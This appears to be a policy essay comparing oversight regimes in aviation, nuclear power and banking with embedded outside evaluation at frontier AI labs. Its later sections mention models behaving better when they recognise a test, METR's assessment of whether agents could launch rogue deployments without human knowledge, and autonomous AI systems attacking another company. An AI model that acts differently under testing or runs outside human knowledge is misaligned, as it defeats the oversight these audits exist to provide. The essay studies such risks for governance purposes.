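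Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of the company's governance. They judge that assurance about models becomes outdated fastest, because new ways of prompting and attacking a model keep appearing. It also costs the most and is the most likely to delay a release. Governance changes slowly, and an auditor needs little specialist knowledge of AI to examine it.

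These ratings are Gomez and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest where auditors and companies will be tempted to put their effort. Checking whether the board has a risk committee takes little effort, and the answer will probably still be right next year, but the public learns much less from it about whether the model can help somebody build a weapon.

A rule can also keep a weak method in use. The Code spares companies some work, in some cases including outside evaluation, if a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks. But if both models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can be about the same even if the new model is much more capable. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and by withholding the exemption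 where there are other reasonable grounds for concern. But someone still has to notice that a benchmark has become too easy, and the company has little reason to look hard.

Standards can favour some tests just because they are convenient. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate tests creates pressure to measure whatever is "readily machine-scoreable", even when evaluators care about something else. A company could have excellent records of multiple-choice tests but little evidence about what its model does over a week of unsupervised work.

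### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described this tendency in *The Audit Society* (1997), which examined the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors usually cannot judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own work. Power called this the "control of control".

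An organisation that wants to pass such an audit has to make its work auditable, for example by setting targets and keeping records of meetings. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. A special office may produce the records while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit has little effect on the work. Or people may begin to do whatever leaves the best record. Either way the audit provides comfort, which Power thought was much of its purpose, hence the book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*. When an audited organisation fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

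A compliance team at an AI company could fill in METR's template, assign the responsibilities listed in the Code and log every prompt, while the researchers ran the same hurried tests as before. Or evaluators might spend their last week before a release writing up justifications instead of testing the model with one more scaffold.

Power interprets many institutions but does not measure how often audits fail, and his account tends to play down the uses of paperwork. The lawyers who challenged DNA evidence found real mistakes by comparing a laboratory's records with its own rules. A false record can also be grounds for legal action, for example under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Power's account fits best where the auditor cannot judge the underlying work and nobody else has a reason to challenge it.

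### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for railways, oil rigs and military aircraft. The EU Code requires a "detailed justification" of why a model's risks are acceptable and an account of what would undermine that justification. This is very similar to a safety case, though the Code does not use the term.

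On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, which manufactured the aircraft, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up its safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

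Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft where the two should never have been close together. The danger had existed for decades, and the safety case was the best opportunity to find it, but the people compiling it got important facts wrong and rated the risk of fire there as tolerable. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it handed over its part of the work. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without properly reading the reports.

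The review traced these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who assumed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. The method was sound, and a competent team could have used it to find the fault. The Nimrod example is therefore evidence against trusting a safety case just because it exists, and against appointing an independent reviewer who doesn't check the work, but not against safety cases in general.

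A similar argument has already been made about AI, though AI companies have nothing like 30 years of experience to make them complacent. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report partly because of the model's clean record in public use. Unlike the Nimrod's reviewers, METR read the argument closely and explained the basis for its own confidence, which is much better practice. Still, a clean record is only as reliable as people's ability to notice incidents, and it is weak evidence about the next model.

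Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operated the aircraft write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for danger. A new name alone is unlikely to achieve much. Having the operators write the case is a better remedy, because they know things about the aircraft that a contractor working from drawings may not. However, it makes the case less independent, and for an AI company it would mean the developer's own evaluators writing the argument that somebody else then has to challenge.

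### Rules about results, and rules that change

Regulators can avoid prescribing a method by prescribing a result. The Code moves in this direction when it recognises that a company may use other means if it can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". This protects good new methods from old rules. The difficulty is the word "demonstrate", because nobody can wait for catastrophes and count them. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that the chance of disaster from a model was below one in 1,000 a year. If the years were independent and equally risky, it would take a clean record of about 3,000 model-years:

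0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Results-based rules are more practical for outcomes that happen often or that testers can provoke. A regulator could require a model's safeguards to withstand a set number of attacks by a skilled outside team, and let the company decide how to design the safeguards. The regulator would then need to check the team's skill, perhaps by first seeing whether it can find a known weakness in a model.

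The Code deals with ageing more directly by requiring companies to revise their own documents regularly, so that they, rather than the drafters, have to keep up with the science. Companies must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models, they must update the risk report every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if better evaluation methods undermine its conclusions.

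The Code also needs revising. In their statement with the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, six or seven releases would go by between reviews, so keeping the Code current would depend mostly on the guidance, and the AI Office would need enough people who follow the frontier closely to write it. More frequent revision would keep the text more up to date, but companies would lose some of the predictability that makes a written rule attractive.

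Martino Lena proposes regulating testing methods less and requiring companies to disclose more of their judgement calls. The AI Office would keep a public list of the choices companies have to make that better science cannot settle, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Companies could choose freely, but they would have to record each choice and the reason for it in the same place, so that officials could see which company differed from the others. She argues that companies now decide for themselves which of these choices to disclose.

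The Code already requires companies to keep track of their "key decisions" and to give the AI Office their reasons on request. But the company decides which decisions are key, and an official must know enough to ask about them. A public list of choices for companies to explain would help with both problems. It would be easy to start from published reports and easy to amend, and a clerk could check that every entry had an answer. Judging whether an answer was any good would still take someone who had made such choices before, and the list could include only choices that somebody had already recognized as choices.

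## Supervisors and delegates inside banks, aircraft makers and nuclear plants

American regulators have long had people inside the companies they oversee. Banking agencies keep full-time examiners at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets an aircraft maker's own engineers approve much of the maker's work. Anthropic has compared the METR staff who now work inside the company to resident bank examiners. All three industries have long records of such arrangements succeeding and failing.

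### Who employs them and what they can do

Examiners at large banks work for the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. An examiner reads internal risk reports and audits, tests samples of the bank's records and meets its managers regularly. When she finds a problem, she drafts a finding, and her superiors decide whether to send it to the bank as a "matter requiring attention". The agency can also lower the bank's confidential rating, which may limit its expansion, or issue a formal order, but she can't do either alone. The OCC generally reassigns the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who leaves her agency must wait a year before working for a bank she recently supervised.

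The FAA must certify that each new aircraft type meets federal standards. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes how the FAA hands much of this work to "designated engineering representatives", or designees. They are employees of the manufacturer, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, who hold key technical jobs and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer usually nominates them and provides most of their pay, while the FAA selects, trains and oversees them. A designee sees whatever an engineer on the project sees, and can approve tests, calculations and designs on the FAA's behalf. Designees do not rotate, because their long familiarity with the product is what makes them useful.

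The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, with at least two at each plant. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. An inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and NRC managers, and the managers consider whether to take enforcement action. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) explains that inspections cover only small samples, which inspectors choose for their importance to safety instead of at random. Inspectors leave minor problems to the company, and they are not allowed to treat the agency's inspection checklists as rules the plant must follow. They live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with its employees. They can now stay at one plant for up to ten years.

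### Judging the engineer instead of the aircraft

Downer, a sociologist, asked why the FAA relies so heavily on the people it regulates. One reason is that designees cost the agency little. But he argues that even an unlimited budget would not solve the problem, because FAA staff lack the close familiarity with each system needed to judge it.

His example is a test in which engineers run a jet engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. On most modern engines that is the front edge of a fan blade, but it can be the root of the blade or elsewhere if the bird is heavier or faster. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots and argued that a faster bird would stress the blade less, but the pilots' union doubted this. Even this simple-looking test depends on contested judgements, and it is only one of many tests on one part of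 the aircraft.

The FAA fell further behind as aircraft technology advanced. In 1989 an internal review found that its staff didn't understand the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 well enough to say what tests it needed, and had delegated practically all of the system's certification work. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees per FAA employee in the two main certification branches rose from about 3 to 11. By 1993, designees were doing 90 to 95 percent of the regulatory work, by GAO's estimate.

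Downer concludes that the FAA has turned a technical problem into a social one. Because it cannot check most of the engineering, it judges whether the engineers are competent, honest and respected by their colleagues. He calls this "second-order" regulation. Much of the evidence is gossip that FAA officials pick up through constant contact with designees, which tells them which teams are careful and which designs make good engineers uneasy. In Collins's terms, the officials have interactional expertise. A British defence regulator described working the same way, and said that one organisation could contain groups he would trust with safety-critical software and others he wouldn't trust to program a slot machine.

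Downer supports this reading with a GAO review of training records for 90 certification engineers. It found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had taken courses in subjects such as leadership and human relations. He sees this as a sign that the FAA's real work is managing people, but it could equally mean that the FAA was neglecting its engineers' technical skills.

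Designees serve both the regulator and the manufacturer, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Several official inquiries dismissed this objection, arguing that crashes are bad for business, and the history of the DC-10 supports that argument. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer points out that manufacturers also stake the whole company on the commercial success of a new model, and that an engineer who helped build a system is not its most impartial judge.

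### What the 737 MAX did to the argument

Downer expected the FAA to notice if important people had serious doubts about a design, but nine years later it did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Since 2009 the FAA had delegated to a unit within Boeing instead of appointing each engineer itself. Boeing chose and managed the unit's members, and its managers stood between them and the FAA. The FAA therefore had less of the personal contact that second-order regulation depends on.

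The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign regulators, found that the FAA had not known enough about Boeing's MCAS software to assess it independently. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could act at lower speeds and move the horizontal tail about four times as far in one step, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on engineers acting for the FAA.

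The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) gave a more damaging account. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey of such employees, 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

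The findings support Downer's claim that the FAA depended on insiders, but they undermine his confidence that it would hear about insiders' doubts. The test result was a number that anybody could have put in an email. In Collins's terms it was relational knowledge, and nobody needed an apprenticeship in aircraft design to understand it. FAA staff also knew too little about MCAS, and if they had understood it better they might have asked about pilots' reaction times. Many people at Boeing seem to have sincerely believed that pilots would cope, so a regulator who trusted their judgement would have made the same mistake.

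In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training requirements. A regulator who judges people instead of machines needs to be able to catch dishonest people who seem trustworthy, and the surest way is to check some of their work directly.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers in such units and barred companies from interfering with them. This restores some of the older system's direct contact. But in 2024 an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's new structure still left room for retaliation against engineers who raised concerns.

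Downer has since argued that aviation's way of managing reliability works only under conditions specific to that industry, and that expecting the same results from nuclear reactors would be a mistake. Aircraft makers can learn from millions of flights by similar aircraft. AI developers have plenty of users to learn from, but their products change much faster than aircraft do.

### How long an inspector should stay

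The NRC has changed its policy on rotating resident inspectors five times. Callan (1997), who ran the agency's staff at the time, gives the history up to then in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*.

| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3 years | Congress feared inspectors would lose their objectivity |
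| 1981 | 5 years | Inspectors were leaving, partly because of moving costs |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO warned that forced moves lost experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Managers wanted objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1998 | 7 years, as a trial | The agency wanted to save on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | The posts were hard to fill |

GAO had found that a resident inspector typically took one to two years to get to know a plant. If learning takes L years and the inspector stays for T years, the share of the posting that she spends fully proficient is

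(T − L) / T

With L = 2, this is 33% for a three-year posting, 60% for five years, 71% for seven and 80% for ten. Each extension adds less than the one before and gives the inspector more time to grow close to the plant's staff.

Many inspectors left long before the limit. In November 1997 the average resident had been at their current plant for only 1.36 years, so many were still learning. The programme lost 11% of its inspectors in 1994 and 22% in 1997. At the 1997 rate, inspectors would stay in the programme for about four and a half years on average. The agency was also sending trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had qualified. Better pay and careers would probably have done more for expertise than a longer limit.

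The latest extension had the same cause. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported it because having to move every seven years made the jobs hard to fill. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the order sent on the Commission's behalf, requires staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention but doesn't mention objectivity. Callan had written that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but he gave no measurement. After more than 40 years of adjusting the limit, the NRC still seems to have little evidence about how long it takes an inspector to become too close to a plant.

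The agency also has less demanding ways to protect both qualities. The NRC (2026) requires resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A new inspector also typically overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months, and so can learn the plant's peculiarities from somebody who doesn't work for the company.

Residents can't be experts in everything. In UCS's *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor recalls teaching a recruit who had 30 years' experience with one type of reactor but was training to work on another. Visiting specialists from the regional offices fill some of the gaps, but the agency is now reducing their role. An NRC staff paper put the planned cut in direct inspection hours at 38 percent. The two residents at each plant will take over some of the specialists' work, and the NRC has ordered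 extra training for them.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Inspectors can fail because they don't understand what they see, understand it but don't press the point, or lack the power to act. Banking has examples of all three, and placing more experts inside a bank directly addresses only the first.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to examine why its supervisors had not done better. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described excessive deference to the banks. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff also feared making mistakes and contradicting their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. Because he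 relied on interviews at one institution after the crisis, he could not show how much deference had contributed to it, but his interviewees had little reason to invent the deference they described.

Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one case, the Spanish bank Santander was paying Goldman to hold shares for it, in a way that would help Santander meet its capital rules. The Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". His team planned to question Goldman firmly about it but raised it gently in the meeting. Afterwards one member worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information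 in future.

That worry had some basis. Collins's laser builders had found that a host could answer every question truthfully and still withhold what mattered, and an examiner who offends a bank may learn less from it. But what she learns is of little use if she keeps quiet to preserve her access.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months in the job, but denied that her finding was the reason. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. The excerpts are a small part of the recordings, and one examiner's dispute can't show how examiners usually behave, but the excerpts match what Beim had heard from other staff.

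### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw their money. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, makes it possible to separate the causes of the failure.

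Part of the failure was that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. They continued to rate its management satisfactory despite known weaknesses. When the bank grew large enough to move into a different supervisory group, the new team took more than a year to produce its first full assessment.

But supervisors had noticed many problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank collapsed. They had also started preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

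Weaker rules and policy explain part of the delay. Congress and the Federal Reserve had relaxed the requirements for banks of this size, and staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr favoured stricter rules, so his emphasis on the relaxation deserves some caution. But supervisors already had the power to issue findings and lower ratings, and they were slow to use it. A more skilled examiner might have spotted the danger in 2021 but could still have spent 2022 waiting for colleagues to agree.

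An AI regulator could reduce this kind of delay by deciding in advance what happens when an inspector reports a serious problem and how long her superiors have to respond. A deadline is easy to write down, and an outsider can check whether the agency met it.

### Do firms buy favour or skill?

Examiners often go on to work for the kind of firm they used to supervise, a problem that conflict-of-interest rules at government AI institutes also try to address. Economists have two main explanations for this hiring. Firms may be rewarding past leniency or buying influence with the examiners' former colleagues, or they may want people who understand the rules. An examiner who hopes for a job as a reward has reason to be lenient, but one who hopes to be hired for her expertise has reason to be demanding, because complicated rules and vigorous enforcement make that expertise more valuable.

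Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this with a large set of public CVs from US banking regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. That fits the skill explanation better than the other explanation, under which firms would hire more when regulators were lenient. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell in the quarters after it hired someone from its regulator, which suggests that the new employees helped to manage risk. But a firm that had already decided to become safer might look for a former regulator to help.

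Both studies looked at overall patterns, which could hide favours by individuals. Studies of particular decisions found more cause for concern. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts became unusually generous to their future employers but not to the other companies they rated. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

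Lobbying offers an unusually clear way to separate skill from connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying for the connection.

Each explanation is evidently true in some cases. Favouritism may be easier when one person decides about a possible future employer, as a patent examiner does, than when a team examines a bank and several managers review the team's findings. An AI evaluator who decides alone whether a company's test was good enough would be more like the patent examiner.

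There is less evidence for rotation, and most of it comes from outside government. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese companies whose lead auditor had to change after a fixed period. Auditors made more corrections to the accounts in the departing auditor's last year and in the new one's first. The new auditor presumably brought a fresh eye, and the old one knew a successor would soon see the work. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found that factory auditors reported fewer violations of labour standards at sites they had visited before. Familiarity may have made them lenient, but the factories may also have fixed the earlier violations.

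Rotation works differently at American state-chartered banks, where state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did under the same rules. This is strong evidence because the fixed schedule kept banks from choosing a lenient examiner for a bad year. The difference seemed to come mainly from the states' greater concern for the local economy, and the paper found no sign that it came from supervisors' hopes of a job in banking.

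Who pays the inspector also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly placed some factories under a new system. It assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution readings are also easy to repeat, whereas an AI regulator would need its own skilled evaluators to recheck an evaluation.

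### Nine regimes compared

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. They examined aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they asked whether public or private bodies design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it.

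Governments tend to do more of the oversight themselves where possible harms are severe and uncertain, information is sensitive, and checking a company's claims is expensive. They also do more where a few large companies dominate the market. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check a company's governance and much of its security under public supervision.

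The researchers compared how industries arrange their audits but did not measure whether the arrangements work. They rate aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. By Downer's figures, however, designees who work for the manufacturers do 90 percent or more of the certification work, while the FAA holds formal responsibility. A law could likewise give a public body full authority over AI audits and still leave it just as dependent on the companies' staff.

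Some of the measures are also crude. Stein and colleagues use salaries to estimate how specialised an auditor's skills are, but salaries don't show whether those skills could be learned from a manual. On their overall scale from 1 to 3, advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that stretches from near credit ratings (1.5) to above nuclear cybersecurity (2.66).

They estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing. The method is to count a regulator's auditing staff for each billion dollars of industry revenue and multiply by the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

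aviation: 28.92 × 25 ≈ 720 people

medical devices: 6.54 × 25 ≈ 160 people

credit ratings: 0.19 × 25 ≈ 5 people

The aviation figure assumes that FAA staff divide their time evenly among their listed duties, and revenue is a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs. AI revenue has also grown a great deal since 2024, so the same calculation would now give much larger numbers. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning that a few dozen people would be a small staff by the standards of aviation or medicine.

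Stein and colleagues also noticed that in several industries, including aviation and medical devices, regulators first learned from their own continued access to companies' information. This helped them write more standardised guidance, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. AI regulators could likewise run evaluations themselves before delegating them. The 737 MAX is a reason to keep some of the work in-house even after delegation begins, because a regulator that stops doing it may lose the ability to tell when its delegates have left something out.

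## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a frontier model only when it was finished, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally, where it could do serious harm, long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model, which nobody can discover by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

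Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. In Collins's terms, a company's procedures are mostly relational knowledge, which it could write down and hand over. Its norms are more likely to be collective knowledge, which an outsider may have to learn by spending time among the staff.

### The September pledges

OpenAI's autonomous AI systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

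In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for other developers. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

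Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without having them work inside the company, so the accord requires less than the two chief executives had promised.

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a large consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

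### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement could matter more than the equipment, because the hosts of Collins's laser builders answered questions but volunteered nothing.

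METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, the biosecurity group whose staff reanalysed the laboratory trial of novices with chatbots. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR's work will be hard to repeat, because a second team would also need Anthropic to let it in.

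METR had worked on weaker terms between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

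In that pilot, a company could withdraw without an announcement before it approved the use of its information. It could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR said that because it depends on good relationships with the companies, it objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It gave those relationships as one reason for doing so, though any careful author might do the same. A New York Fed examiner had similarly worried that criticism would discourage Goldman Sachs from volunteering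 information. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards next time on what companies should disclose.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

If AI speeds up AI research, a company could develop dangerous models faster than anyone outside expects. On 5 November METR published its estimate of how much this had happened at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. That is about 28 person-weeks for one question about one company, not counting the time of the Anthropic staff who helped.

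Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and made researchers available to explain what the internal figures meant. It could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on the company's measurements.

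The benchmark part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

ratio = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

In its main analysis, METR estimated that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as it had earlier, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

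The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. The earlier period may also be a poor baseline, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9, but measured against a more typical earlier pace of 13 points a year, it would be about 1.5.

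METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That phrase omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which is important because much research consists of deciding what to try next.

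METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the causes add together, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without it Anthropic would still have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that staff now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls very little weight because its own trials with programmers had shown that people misjudge how much AI helps them. An evaluator without that background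 might have given the estimate much more weight.

### Two versions of one risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report Anthropic issued in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had mainly complained that the evidence was inadequate. This time it had months of access and a private version of the report, and it disputed one of Anthropic's own judgements.

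In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

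Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its central estimate but left out the company's doubts. Even a skilled reader could not have recovered the missing sentence from the public text alone, but anyone could have found it in an afternoon by comparing the two versions.

A good analyst can still learn something from public figures. In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, applied several standard economic models, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if the calculation was right, it would not show how fast the models themselves were improving, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have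 to wait for a training run. METR needed the internal scores to measure that.

### Secret, tacit or unknown

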